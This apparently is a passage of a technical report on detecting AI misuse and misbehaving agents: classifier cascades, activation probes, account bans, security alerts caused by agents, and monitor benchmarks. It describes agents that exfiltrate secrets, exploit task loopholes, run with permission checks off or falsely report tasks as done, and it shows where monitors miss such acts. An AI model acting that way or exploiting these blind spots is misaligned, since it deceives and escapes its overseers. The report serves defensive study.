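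The volume is also much larger. Euronews (2025) reported that ChatGPT had some 700 million weekly users in September 2025. If each of them sent ten messages a week, the service would receive about a billion messages a day. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly refuse about a million of them. It would also have to check every message, which takes computing power. Using a second language model as capable as the one it monitors could double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

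### Anthropic's first classifiers

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but some users find ways around the training. In early 2025 Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described an additional defence, a pair of classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers started with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote examples of allowed and forbidden conversations, and the researchers trained the classifiers on them. The harmless examples were essential for limiting unnecessary refusals.

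One classifier checked the user's input. The other checked the answer as the model produced it, estimating after every token how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. Users could start reading immediately, but every token was another chance for a false alarm to cut the answer off.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges that an early prototype refused too many harmless queries and took a lot of computing power to run. An improved version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant, as it amounted to only 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000.

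### The cost and recall of a cascade

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question because some answers look dangerous only in that context. The new classifier was harder to evade but needed 50% more compute than the old pair. The researchers therefore built a cascade, in which a classifier that needs less compute checks everything first and passes only what looks suspicious to the exchange classifier.

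Let c₁ be the cost of the first check and c₂ the cost of the second, both as a share of the cost of producing the answer. Let r₁ be the share of traffic that the first check passes on. Every item incurs c₁, and a share r₁ also incurs c₂:

average cost = c₁ + r₁c₂

If the first check adds 0.1% overhead and sends 5% of traffic to a second check that adds 20%, the average overhead is 0.1% + 5% × 20% = 1.1%. Running the second check on all traffic would add 20%.

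The system catches a harmful item only if both stages mark it, so recall is a product:

overall recall = (first stage's recall) × (second stage's recall on what it receives)

The second factor can differ from the second stage's recall on all harmful items. It will be higher if the same items are easy for both stages, because the first stage has already dropped many of the hard ones.

The table compares two thresholds for the first stage. It assumes that the second stage recognises 95% of the harmful items that reach it.

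| First stage | Share passed on | First-stage recall | Average cost | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 1% | 80% | 0.3% | 76% |
| Low threshold | 5% | 99% | 1.1% | 94% |
| None (second check on everything) | 100% | n/a | 20% | 95% |

Lowering the threshold adds 0.8% to the cost of an answer and catches 18 more of every 100 harmful items. The second stage can correct a false alarm from the first, but it never receives an item that the first stage missed. The first stage should therefore favour recall until the extra checks cost more than the extra catches are worth.

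Users hardly notice the first stage's false alarms. In the second row, the first stage wrongly flags about 5% of harmless traffic. If the second stage wrongly confirms 1% of those flags, the system refuses 0.05% of harmless traffic. That 1% is harder to achieve than on ordinary harmless traffic, because the harmless items that reach the second stage already look suspicious.

Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attack examples, and that stage passed about 10% of traffic to the second. On the same traffic, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second. By the formula, the cascade uses 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 times as much compute as the second stage alone would on all traffic, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that, the share the researchers report. A large further saving therefore required a first stage that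 used less compute, since passing on less traffic would have saved little.

A first stage can also have an easier task than the second. Cunningham and colleagues mention an OpenAI system whose first tier only determines whether content relates to biology. A classifier that uses more compute then checks whether the content is dangerous. High recall is easier to achieve on the first question, because the classifier doesn't have to distinguish dangerous biology questions from harmless ones. OpenAI also uses a cascade for its internal agents.

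Losses accumulate across the stages of a cascade, so five stages that each keep 95% of the harmful items they receive together catch only 77%. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) tested a related design that ends agent runs early when they seem likely to fail, with a fixed target for overall recall. Dividing the permitted loss of recall evenly among the checks removed almost all of the compute savings, while dividing it according to how much compute each check could save reduced computing by up to 60%. Misuse detection is a different application, but a company with several layers of detectors must also decide how much recall each layer may lose.

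### Activation probes

The cheaper first stage was an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its text. As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

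Probes add little computation because the model already computes their input, x, to produce its answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had already used language models as a second stage after probes, a design it describes as the first of its kind.

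A probe that scores every token can stop a harmless answer because of one outlying score, as the output classifier of 2025 could. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged scores over 16 consecutive tokens in training and penalised confident false alarms heavily. Their probe almost matched a small language model at recognising attacks, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The system then uses a weighted average of both scores to reach a verdict. This works better than either score alone, partly because a probe and a text classifier tend to make different mistakes.

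The researchers tested this system for a month from 1 December 2025 in a shadow deployment, in which detectors score real traffic but don't block anything. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or fewer than one in 100 of those that the probe had passed on. They compared it with their earlier designs:

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
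| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* claims an 87% drop in refusals, with roughly 1% added computation on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The 87% comes from comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Against the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third. The table's comparison is probably fairer, because the 0.38% was an increase in total refusals in a small sample, while the 0.05% and 0.073% are shares of traffic that the classifiers would block. The last redesign cut computation eightfold but raised refusals from 0.036% to 0.050%.

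Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, which makes it a flag rate. The two rates are probably close. If one query in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with such weapons, at least 49 of every 50 refusals would be of harmless queries.

A provider can also make each false positive less disruptive to the user. In July 2026 Anthropic introduced a stricter classifier for Claude Fable 5, and UC Today expected it to raise more false alarms on routine coding and debugging (*Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*). Flagged requests go to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Because users still get an answer, Anthropic can tolerate a higher false positive rate than if it refused the requests.

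### Long inputs and unfamiliar traffic

Probes need little compute, but that is useful only if they still work on traffic that differs from their training data. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but some test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. These were mostly computer code, with a request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code.

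A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, because a few harmful sentences barely change an average over a million tokens. Using the highest score instead avoids this dilution, but a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. One such probe caught all the attacks in long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

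The team's preferred probe averages scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Training a different probe on long prompts gave similar overall accuracy but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the subject. The preferred probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, such as how a famous breach happened. In longer harmless conversations about security, the rate was 11.5%. The probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 8.6% of short ones.

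An average false positive rate therefore does not show that security professionals would get far more refusals than other users. The average would also change with the mix of customers. If harmless security questions grew from 1% to 10% of short prompts, the probe's false positive rate would rise from about 0.8% to 1.3%, even with the same probe and threshold.

The researchers chose the threshold by weighting three kinds of error. A percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a point of missed attacks and 25 times as much as a point of false alarms on security questions. They wanted ordinary users to almost never trigger the detector, but accepted occasional false alarms on security questions.

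Those weights suit a detector that makes the final decision, but a first stage needs a different setting. Kramár and colleagues gave their cascade two thresholds. It clears prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores and sends only the rest to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, and a cascade could outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Most of the error ranges overlapped, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Because the language model never checks high-scoring prompts, it cannot correct the probe's most confident false alarms, whereas Anthropic's second stage examines everything its probe flags.

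### Judging a whole account

Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned after their users committed crimes while posing as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. A request to draft a letter from a law firm is usually innocent, but dozens of such requests for firms that don't exist are strong evidence of fraud.

Counting flags per account can make a weak detector more precise. Consider a hypothetical service with 10 million users, 1,000 of whom are criminals, where each user has 100 conversations. A detector flags 0.5% of harmless users' conversations and 10% of criminals' conversations. It raises 5 million false flags and 10,000 true ones, a precision of 0.2%. If the company investigates only accounts with at least five flags, and flags are independent, about 98% of the criminals reach that number, as do about 1,600 harmless users. Precision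 rises to about 38%.

In practice, however, false flags are concentrated among certain users. Google's preferred probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions. If the detector flags a security researcher's legitimate conversations at that rate, she has about an 81% chance of reaching five flags in 100 conversations. Extra conversations usually help to clear a typical harmless user, but they make this researcher look more suspicious.

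A mistaken ban also does more harm than a mistaken refusal, which withholds only one answer, because a ban can interrupt a customer's work and block access to stored conversations. OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024 describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations, sends warnings and may close the account after repeated misuse. People typically review the individual violations that can lead to a closure, and a person reviews any appeal. Under "indicators of accuracy", the report describes this review process and gives a test result for OpenAI's content classifier, but no error rate for closed accounts.

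### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic has published half-yearly totals of bans and appeals since *Platform Security* (2025). The later figures come from *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), the next edition, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from these totals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, share of appeals | Overturned, share of bans |
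|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. The higher share of successful appeals could be due to a less accurate detector, more lenient reviewers or a different mix of bans. Anthropic doesn't break down the totals by reason or detector, or state how many bans followed human review. It has also changed how it defines these bans. The early figures refer to breaches of the usage policy, while the two most recent editions also mention the terms of service and the rules on supported countries. A user banned for living in an unsupported country may have done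 nothing a misuse detector would look for.

The totals allow only a rough estimate of how many bans were wrong. If every user who didn't appeal deserved the ban, and reviewers decided every appeal correctly, 42,000 of the bans in early 2026 were mistakes. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the number would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably in between, because innocent users have more reason to appeal but many won't. Calculating a false positive rate would also require the number of harmless accounts that Anthropic screened.

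OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists government requests and child-safety reports for the first half of 2026 but no overall total for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI does publish moderation data for the EU, but these data count warnings as suspensions and can include several actions for one piece of content, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. The number of "suspensions" therefore does not show how many customers lost access.

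Online platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission. Most of Anthropic's reversal rates are about a tenth of that, but this doesn't show that its bans are more accurate. The Commission's figure includes decisions about single posts as well as whole accounts, and a low reversal rate can result from reviewers who are reluctant to overturn decisions as easily as from good detectors.

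Some wrongful bans result from faults unrelated to a detector's judgement. In *Account Deactivated*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's user forum, a support reply acknowledged that a known issue had incorrectly deactivated some accounts. The user who started the thread had read that OpenAI was rejecting appeals from people affected by the fault. The reply asked anyone still locked out to open a support ticket but did not give the number of accounts affected.

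## Alert volumes from company agents in 2026

Anthropic and Google trained their classifiers on examples of the traffic they meant to screen. Companies that gave AI agents to their staff in 2026 often already had detectors that security teams had built to catch human intruders and malware. Ordinary agent work sets off many of these detectors.

### Why agents trigger existing detectors

Many detection rules look for intruders by flagging things that employees rarely do, such as opening 200 files in a minute, working at four in the morning or searching a laptop for access keys. A coding agent may do all of these during a routine task. It works as fast as the model and its tools allow, and it can keep running after the developer has gone home.

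*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) gives more examples of legitimate agent behaviour that detection software can't distinguish from the early stages of an intrusion. Agents open command shells, download packages, run security tools and create tunnels that connect a laptop to the public internet. Fishbein wrote the analysis for Intezer, which sells automated alert triage.

A coding agent also usually runs on the developer's computer with the developer's credentials, so its actions appear in the logs under her name. Before agents, if suspicious commands ran on an employee's computer without her knowledge, an attacker had probably taken it over, but now her agent may have run them.

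A behavioural baseline works poorly both before and after it adapts to an agent. Suppose a developer opens 50 files a day on average, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 20. An intruder who uses her account to copy 2,000 files is almost 100 standard deviations above normal. If she then starts using an agent, and the account opens 1,500 files a day with a standard deviation of 600, the agent's activity sets off false alarms until the baseline adapts. After that, the intruder's 2,000 files are less than one standard deviation above normal, so the theft raises no alarm. Axelsson warned that an intruder could gradually train a detector this way, but here the agent does it without anyone intending harm.

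### Intezer's count of AI-related alerts

Fishbein reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from Intezer's customers and found that roughly 73,000, or 0.43%, involved AI tools or agents. The number of these AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, to nearly eight times its earlier level, which is growth of about 67% a month. Intezer published the analysis in August, and The Hacker News republished it in September as *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026).

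Part of the growth may come from customers Intezer took on during the period, who would raise the number of alerts even if no customer's agents triggered more than before. Fishbein doesn't give the number of customers. New customers would have less effect on the share of alerts that involve AI, but she uses the 685% figure for the share in one place and for the volume in another. She also mentions an 18-fold rise in six months, which is a similar monthly rate but must include months outside February to June, the only period for which she considers reporting stable across regions.

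Fishbein sorted the AI-related alerts by the activity behind them. The numbers in the last column are calculated from her percentages.

| Category | Definition | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Legitimate activity that set off a detection written before AI agents existed | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Security risk | A real exposure without a compromise, such as an agent running with its permission checks turned off | 5.8% | 4,200 |
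| Real attack | A confirmed compromise or attacker operation | 0.02% | 15 |

The real attacks were all phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait, such as a fake invitation to advertise on Google's Gemini. None of the 73,000 alerts was a confirmed case of an agent attacking the company that ran it. However, the count excludes attacks that raised no alert, and Intezer, which classified the alerts, sells a product for removing noise.

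A few ill-suited detection rules caused much of the noise. One detection at one customer produced 55% of the alerts that Intezer's system rated critical. It treated a standard Windows program, Expand.exe, as a sign that an attacker was moving tools between computers, when a coding agent was only setting up its working environment. At several customers, the genuine installer for Anthropic's desktop app triggered an alert for ransomware (malware that locks files and demands payment). Among the noisiest detections, 77% to 99% of alerts on AI activity were benign.

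Whether an alert counts as noise or as a risk depends partly on company policy. Coding agents can be started with an option, in one case called "yolo", that lets them act without asking the user. Fishbein considers this the main security risk, because malicious code that reaches such an agent can run unchecked. Launches with this option are also the largest single source of false positives. They can trigger an alert for DLL injection, a way of hiding malicious code inside another program. If a developer has only started an agent this way, the alert is wrong about the cause but still indicates a real exposure. A company that permits the option might count the same alert as noise.

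Intezer's automated triage had handled these alerts before Fishbein classified them. It closed 81.7%, sent 5.4% to a human analyst and flagged the rest for follow-up. Risks and attacks made up 5.8% of the alerts, so even if every alert sent to an analyst was a risk or an attack, at least 300 risks and attacks didn't go directly to an analyst. Fishbein doesn't say how many risks and attacks the system closed, which would show how many were missed in exchange for the smaller workload.

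The alerts also cover only part of employees' AI use. The detectors on employees' computers are rarely triggered when staff paste documents into a chatbot or give an outside AI app access to their work accounts, although data may leave the company this way.

### Linking an action to an agent

Fishbein's first recommendation is to rewrite the old rules that fire on routine agent work. This is safe only if the rewritten rules can distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, because the same command from a person might still mean an attack.

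On a single computer, the chain of programs that started a command is one clue to whether an agent ran it. In one of Intezer's cases, the code editor Cursor launched PowerShell, the Windows command tool, which then launched a system program to copy another program's memory. Attackers use this technique to steal passwords. Cursor's place at the start of the chain indicates that its agent ran the command, and Fishbein thinks the agent was probably trying to fix a bug.

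The chain doesn't show why the agent ran it. The developer may have asked for it, the model may have chosen it, or instructions hidden in a file may have hijacked the agent. An investigator needs the agent's own log to tell which happened. A blanket exception for coding agents could hide both hijacking and carelessness. In another case, an agent that needed one access token wrote every secret in a Mac's password store to a temporary file.

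Fishbein suggests running agents in a container or virtual machine, an isolated environment with restricted access. This makes the agent's activity easier to separate from the user's, and the agent can reach fewer secrets if something goes wrong.

### Salesforce's behavioural baselines

Salesforce, a business software company, lets customers build agents on its Agentforce platform. Rittinghouse and Huang (2026) described in a March conference talk, *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, how the company reduces about 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts. The technical details come from a third party's notes on the talk's transcript, also titled *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, so they may contain small errors.

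Salesforce's platform serves 55,000 organisations and has more than 12,000 active agents a day. Each customer builds agents for its own purposes, so one list of forbidden actions can't cover them all. Salesforce also can't read the prompts, because they are customers' data. Its detector therefore examines what agents do, such as the tools they call and the data they read. It mainly looks for abuse in which each action is permitted but the combination is harmful.

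The team's logs recorded what had happened but often not which user and agent had caused it, so analysts could not distinguish a very active user from a hijacked agent. Engineers first had to add structured log entries that link the user, the agent and the action.

With those links in place, the detector could compare each session with three baselines, one each for the user, the agent and the organisation. It scores a session by how many standard deviations it lies from normal:

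z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the value for this session, μ the usual average and σ the standard deviation. If an agent reads an average of 40 customer records a session, with a standard deviation of 10, a session with 400 reads gets a score of 36. Reading 400 records might be normal for a user who also exports monthly reports by hand. Agents usually do a narrower range of work than people, and the speakers said that adding agent baselines to user baselines substantially reduced false positives. The notes don't include a figure for the reduction.

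Combining the baselines can reduce false alarms further. If each one wrongly marked 1% of harmless sessions and their errors were independent, all three would wrongly mark only one harmless session in a million. Real errors overlap more. For example, at the end of a quarter, a sales manager, her reporting agent and her whole organisation may all read more data than usual for the same innocent reason.

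The detector measures the breadth and rarity of data access. Breadth covers the number of database calls in a session and the share of the available data the agent reads, which helps to reveal bulk theft. Rarity depends on how often agents normally read a particular database column, and fields marked as personal data receive special attention. An expenses agent that reads a single passport number for the first time would score low on breadth but high on rarity.

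The team also tried scoring the complexity of database queries, expecting thieves to write unusually complicated ones. This failed because the agents write the queries themselves, so the score mostly reflected how someone had designed the agent. The team also dropped a version that combined several tables of log data for context. Using a single table cut the model's retraining time to a third. For the final score, the team chose a simple measure of distance from normal over potentially more accurate methods so that it could explain each alert to investigators.

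New agents cause extra alerts for about their first 14 days because there isn't yet enough data for a reliable baseline. For values that follow a bell curve, the relative error in an estimated standard deviation is about 1/√(2(n − 1)), where n is the number of sessions. The estimate is typically off by 35% after five sessions, but by only 7% after 100. The speakers advised security teams to plan for this period, since analysts who aren't warned about the early alerts may lose trust in the system. If abuse begins on an agent's first day, the agent's baseline also has no earlier normal behaviour to compare it with, although the user and organisation baselines might still help.

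Salesforce calculates the baselines overnight and scores sessions against the previous day's, so detection takes 12 to 24 hours. An agent could copy a whole database in that time. The team plans to score sessions while they are running and eventually to stop the most extreme ones automatically.

### What thirty alerts a day can show

Salesforce's figure of 60,000 prompts per alert measures only how often the detector raised an alert. Picking 30 prompts at random each day would give the same ratio. The notes call the figure a signal-to-noise ratio, but that would require knowing how many of the alerts were true, and the team was still scoring past alerts as right or wrong at the time of the talk. The number of alerts was also partly the team's choice. A team can shorten any queue by raising the threshold, and the speakers described adjusting the detector until it produced the desired number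 of alerts.

The number of alerts sets an upper limit on the false positive rate. Even if all 30 alerts were false, Salesforce would wrongly mark only about one harmless prompt in 60,000 (0.0017%). Few of the intrusion detectors that Axelsson reviewed came close to that rate. The number of alerts also limits how high precision and recall can both be for a given amount of abuse. The table assumes exactly 30 alerts a day, each about a different prompt.

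| Harmful prompts a day | Base rate | Highest possible precision | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 600,000 | 10% | 100% |
| 30 | 1 in 60,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 300 | 1 in 6,000 | 100% | 10% |

If there were three harmful prompts a day, at least 27 of the 30 alerts would be false. If there were 300, the detector would miss at least 270. The same reasoning applies to other published counts, such as OpenAI's. To estimate how many alerts are false and how many harmful prompts are missed, Salesforce would have to label its alerts and either stage attacks or inspect a sample of sessions that raised no alert. It was planning to stage such attacks in a controlled environment before allowing any automatic response.

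### Tests on labelled agent runs

Researchers can measure precision and recall directly if they know which runs are harmful. Companies rarely publish their agents' runs, so *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to generate 9,429 runs of coding agents, based on 127 patterns of security incidents. In a rogue run, the agent departs from its task at a known step, for example by hiding passwords in the description of a code change. The detectors saw one proposed step at a time, before the agent carried it out.

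The main test used 216 runs, half of them rogue, based on incidents not used to develop the detectors. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model given a prompt about safety, caught 103 of the 108 rogue runs (95.4%) and wrongly flagged 6 of the 108 clean ones (5.6%).

Felicia and colleagues calculate that precision would be about 60% if 8.1% of runs were rogue, as in their larger test set. They consider that base rate conservative because failure rates are far higher on other benchmarks. But some of those benchmarks are designed to provoke misbehaviour, so they are a poor guide to everyday work. The next table applies Axelsson's formula to other base rates. Because there were only six false alarms, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6% to 11.6%. The last column shows the resulting range.

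| Share of runs that are rogue | Precision | False alerts per true alert | Plausible range of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 0.06 | 89–97% |
| 8.1% | 60% | 0.7 | 42–76% |
| 1% | 15% | 6 | 8–27% |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 59 | 0.8–3.5% |

The false positive rate might be lower on real traffic, because each clean run in this test had the same task as a rogue run, and those tasks probably offer more opportunities for suspicious-looking behaviour than average work. But real logs are messier than generated ones, which could raise the rate.

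OpenAI's o4-mini was more useful for detecting rare events. It caught only 88% of rogue runs, but it wrongly flagged just 0.9% of clean ones. If 0.1% of runs were rogue, about 9% of its alerts would be correct, five times the share for GPT-4.1-mini.

Felicia and colleagues also tested 847 fixed text patterns of the kind many security products use. These caught 86% of rogue runs but flagged 78% of clean ones. On average, the first alarm came five steps before the agent did anything wrong. An alarm on an innocent command at step 3 counts as a catch if the agent goes rogue at step 8. Only 23% of the patterns' detections came within three steps after the misbehaviour began, about the same as with random timing. The figure for GPT-4.1-mini was 89%.

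A cascade of the patterns and the language model did worse than the language model alone, with a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 44%. As in Google's cascade, the model received only the uncertain cases, so it couldn't correct the patterns' high-confidence false alarms.

A monitor that catches known kinds of misbehaviour may also miss other kinds. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to recognise insecure code. The share of insecure code it missed in the test fell from 59% to zero, and it raised false alarms on only 3% of harmless code. But it missed 86% of the coding answers that exploited loopholes in the task. After training on all the categories together, the model still missed 70% of a type of loophole-seeking that it hadn't seen in training, compared with 49% for the untrained model.

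When Yang and colleagues asked monitors to quote evidence for each answer they flagged, the monitors missed fewer open safety violations but flagged far more harmless answers. Perhaps a model that has to look for suspicious passages usually finds one. Most of the test items are answers to single questions or coding tasks, so the effect on long agent runs could differ.

### Alerts about tasks that only seem finished

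Companies also want alerts when agents fail at their work without harmful intent. For example, an airline's agent may tell a customer it has refunded $686 when the database contains no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and looks for it in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs.

The detector was a simple classifier that looks at which words and word pairs occur in a run. It ranked the runs by suspicion and flagged a fixed share at the top:

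| Flag rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

At a 10% flag rate, half of the flags were wrong. Some of these errors were unavoidable. With F for the flag rate and the earlier symbols for recall and base rate,

precision = rb / F

About 7% of the runs in this comparison were false successes. If a detector had to flag 10% of runs, at least 30% of its flags would be wrong, even if it caught every false success. A company that sets its flag rate according to how many reviewers it has therefore also limits how precise its detector can be.

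Advani concludes that the detector is suitable for triage but not for acting alone. Advani also found it far better than asking a large language model to judge whether the agent succeeded. At the 10% flag rate, the detector found 72% of false successes, while the best such judge found 13%.

This comparison seems unfair to the judge. By the formula, the detector's figures imply a base rate of about 7%, and the judge's imply about 45%. The higher rate fits the smaller, more evenly balanced set of runs on which Advani tested the judges. If 45% of runs are false successes and a judge may flag only 10% of runs, even a perfect judge can find no more than 22% of the false successes.

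The detector still does better on a measure that doesn't depend on the base rate. It ranked a random false success above a random real one about 83% of the time, compared with at most 64% for the judges. Language models tended to rate a run as successful when the agent sounded confident, and giving them the full task specification hardly helped. The detector relies on the vocabulary of the industry it was trained on. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the figure fell to about 67%.

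### Errors over a long run

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, October 2026) measured false alarms both per call and per run. Raghav gave an agent a secret, such as an access token, with instructions never to share it. A second agent then asked for the secret over as many as 20 rounds of conversation. The first agent often refused several times before revealing it.

An activation probe used the agent's internal activity just before each model call produced output to estimate whether the output would contain the secret. Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in control runs, in which nobody asked for the secret. In new test runs on the open model Qwen3-32B, the probe flagged 31 of the 38 calls that leaked the secret (82%). It also flagged 5.5% of calls in runs where the agent never revealed the secret. Only 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks.

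The three detectors below have almost the same false positive rate, and their precision varies mostly because the base rates differ. The base rate and false positive rate for Advani's detector, the base rate for Raghav's probe and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

| Detector | Unit | Base rate | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Precision at a base rate of 0.1% |
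|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini in *StepShield* | Run | 8.1% | 95% | 5.6% | 60% | 1.7% |
| Advani's detector, 10% flag rate | Run | 7% | 72% | 5.4% | 50% | 1.3% |
| Raghav's probe | Call | 2.1% | 82% | 5.5% | 24% | 1.5% |

Raghav's result is worse than it looks in this table, because it counts calls and a run contains many of them. With independent errors and a false positive rate of f per call, the chance that a harmless run of n calls receives at least one flag is

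1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The runs in which the agent kept refusing had a median of 23 calls after it first read the secret. At the intended rate of 5% per call, the formula predicts that 69% of these runs would be flagged, and 59% actually were. A company that stopped an agent at the first flag would therefore have interrupted most of the runs in which the agent behaved correctly.

The formula overstates the result because false flags cluster. Suppose half of all runs never trigger the detector and the other half trigger it on 10% of calls. The average is still 5% per call, but only 46% of 23-call runs receive a flag. More generally,

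share of runs flagged = nf / m

where m is the average number of flags in a flagged run. For Raghav's refusing runs, m was about 2. More clustering means a higher m and fewer flagged runs.

Some of the clustering came from differences between tasks. In refusing runs, the probe flagged 14.3% of calls in a scenario involving an integration code and 1.9% in one about a confidential price limit. With 23 calls per run and independent errors, 97% of runs in the first scenario and 36% in the second would be flagged at least once. If all five scenarios had equal numbers of refusing runs, the predicted average would be about 64%, compared with 73% for a formula that uses the overall rate of 5.5%. Task differences could therefore account for more than half of the gap between the formula and the observed 59%. Variation in run length probably accounts for some of the rest, because a very long run counts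 only once, however many flags it gets.

Run length also affects the other detectors' false positive rates. The generated runs in *StepShield* average about 13 steps. If GPT-4.1-mini's errors were independent across steps, its false positive rate of 5.6% per run would mean about 0.45% per step, and a harmless run of 50 steps would have about a 20% chance of being flagged. That chance would be lower if errors clustered in the same runs, but probably still well above 5.6%.

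The probe also flags disclosures that the rules allow. When Raghav changed the agent's instructions to permit sharing, the probe still flagged at least 97% of disclosures made right after the agent had read the secret. It detects that a disclosure is coming, largely regardless of whether the disclosure is forbidden. In a company where agents legitimately pass credentials to each other, many of its alerts would be benign positives.

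The high recall may not carry over to other settings either. The runs all followed one template, and every secret was an exact string that a simple text filter could have caught. A basic text classifier trained on the same examples did almost as well as the probe, so most of the benefit came from the labelled examples. A language model that read the conversation but wasn't trained on those examples caught only 26% of the leaking calls and flagged a similar share of harmless ones.

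Raghav also looked for a threshold strict enough to stop an agent automatically. With a threshold that flags only about one in 20 refusing runs, the probe catches 10 of the 38 leaking runs (26%). Requiring a second, text-based detector to agree didn't help, because that detector missed most leaks at such strict settings. The 26% figure is somewhat optimistic, since Raghav chose the threshold on the same runs he tested it on. A threshold chosen on the probe's training runs was meant to flag 5% of refusing runs but flagged 29% of new ones.

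## Language models as first readers of alerts, 2024 to 2026

At realistic base rates, most alerts from these detectors would be false, so someone still has to sort them. Filters and playbooks handle only cases that somebody anticipated. A language model that can search an organisation's logs can also investigate unfamiliar alerts. Like an analyst, it can look up what else a user did that day, check an address against a threat database and give reasons for its verdict. Some companies now let such models close alerts that no person has read.

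### The case for reading every alert

Supporters argue mainly that analysts lack the time to investigate every alert. IT-Online's *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (2026) reports a survey of 250 IT and security professionals, presented by the vendor Prophet Security. The average investigation took about 75 minutes, and organisations left 28% of alerts uninvestigated for lack of time or staff. For the same reason, 40% had disabled detection rules or considered it. Other estimates are higher. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) puts the unread share at nearly half in many organisations, and *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026) cites 63% from a survey by the vendor Vectra AI. These estimates vary too much to rely on any one of them, but they all mean that many alerts go unread.

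A model can read an alert for much less. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes 13 seconds and costs about $0.11 per alert. Reading the 10,009 daily alerts in the example of a million runs would cost about $1,100 a day at that rate, instead of $150,000. An alert would need only a 1 in 270,000 chance of being true to justify a review, instead of 1 in 2,000. Almost every alert would be worth reading, provided the model can recognise an attack.

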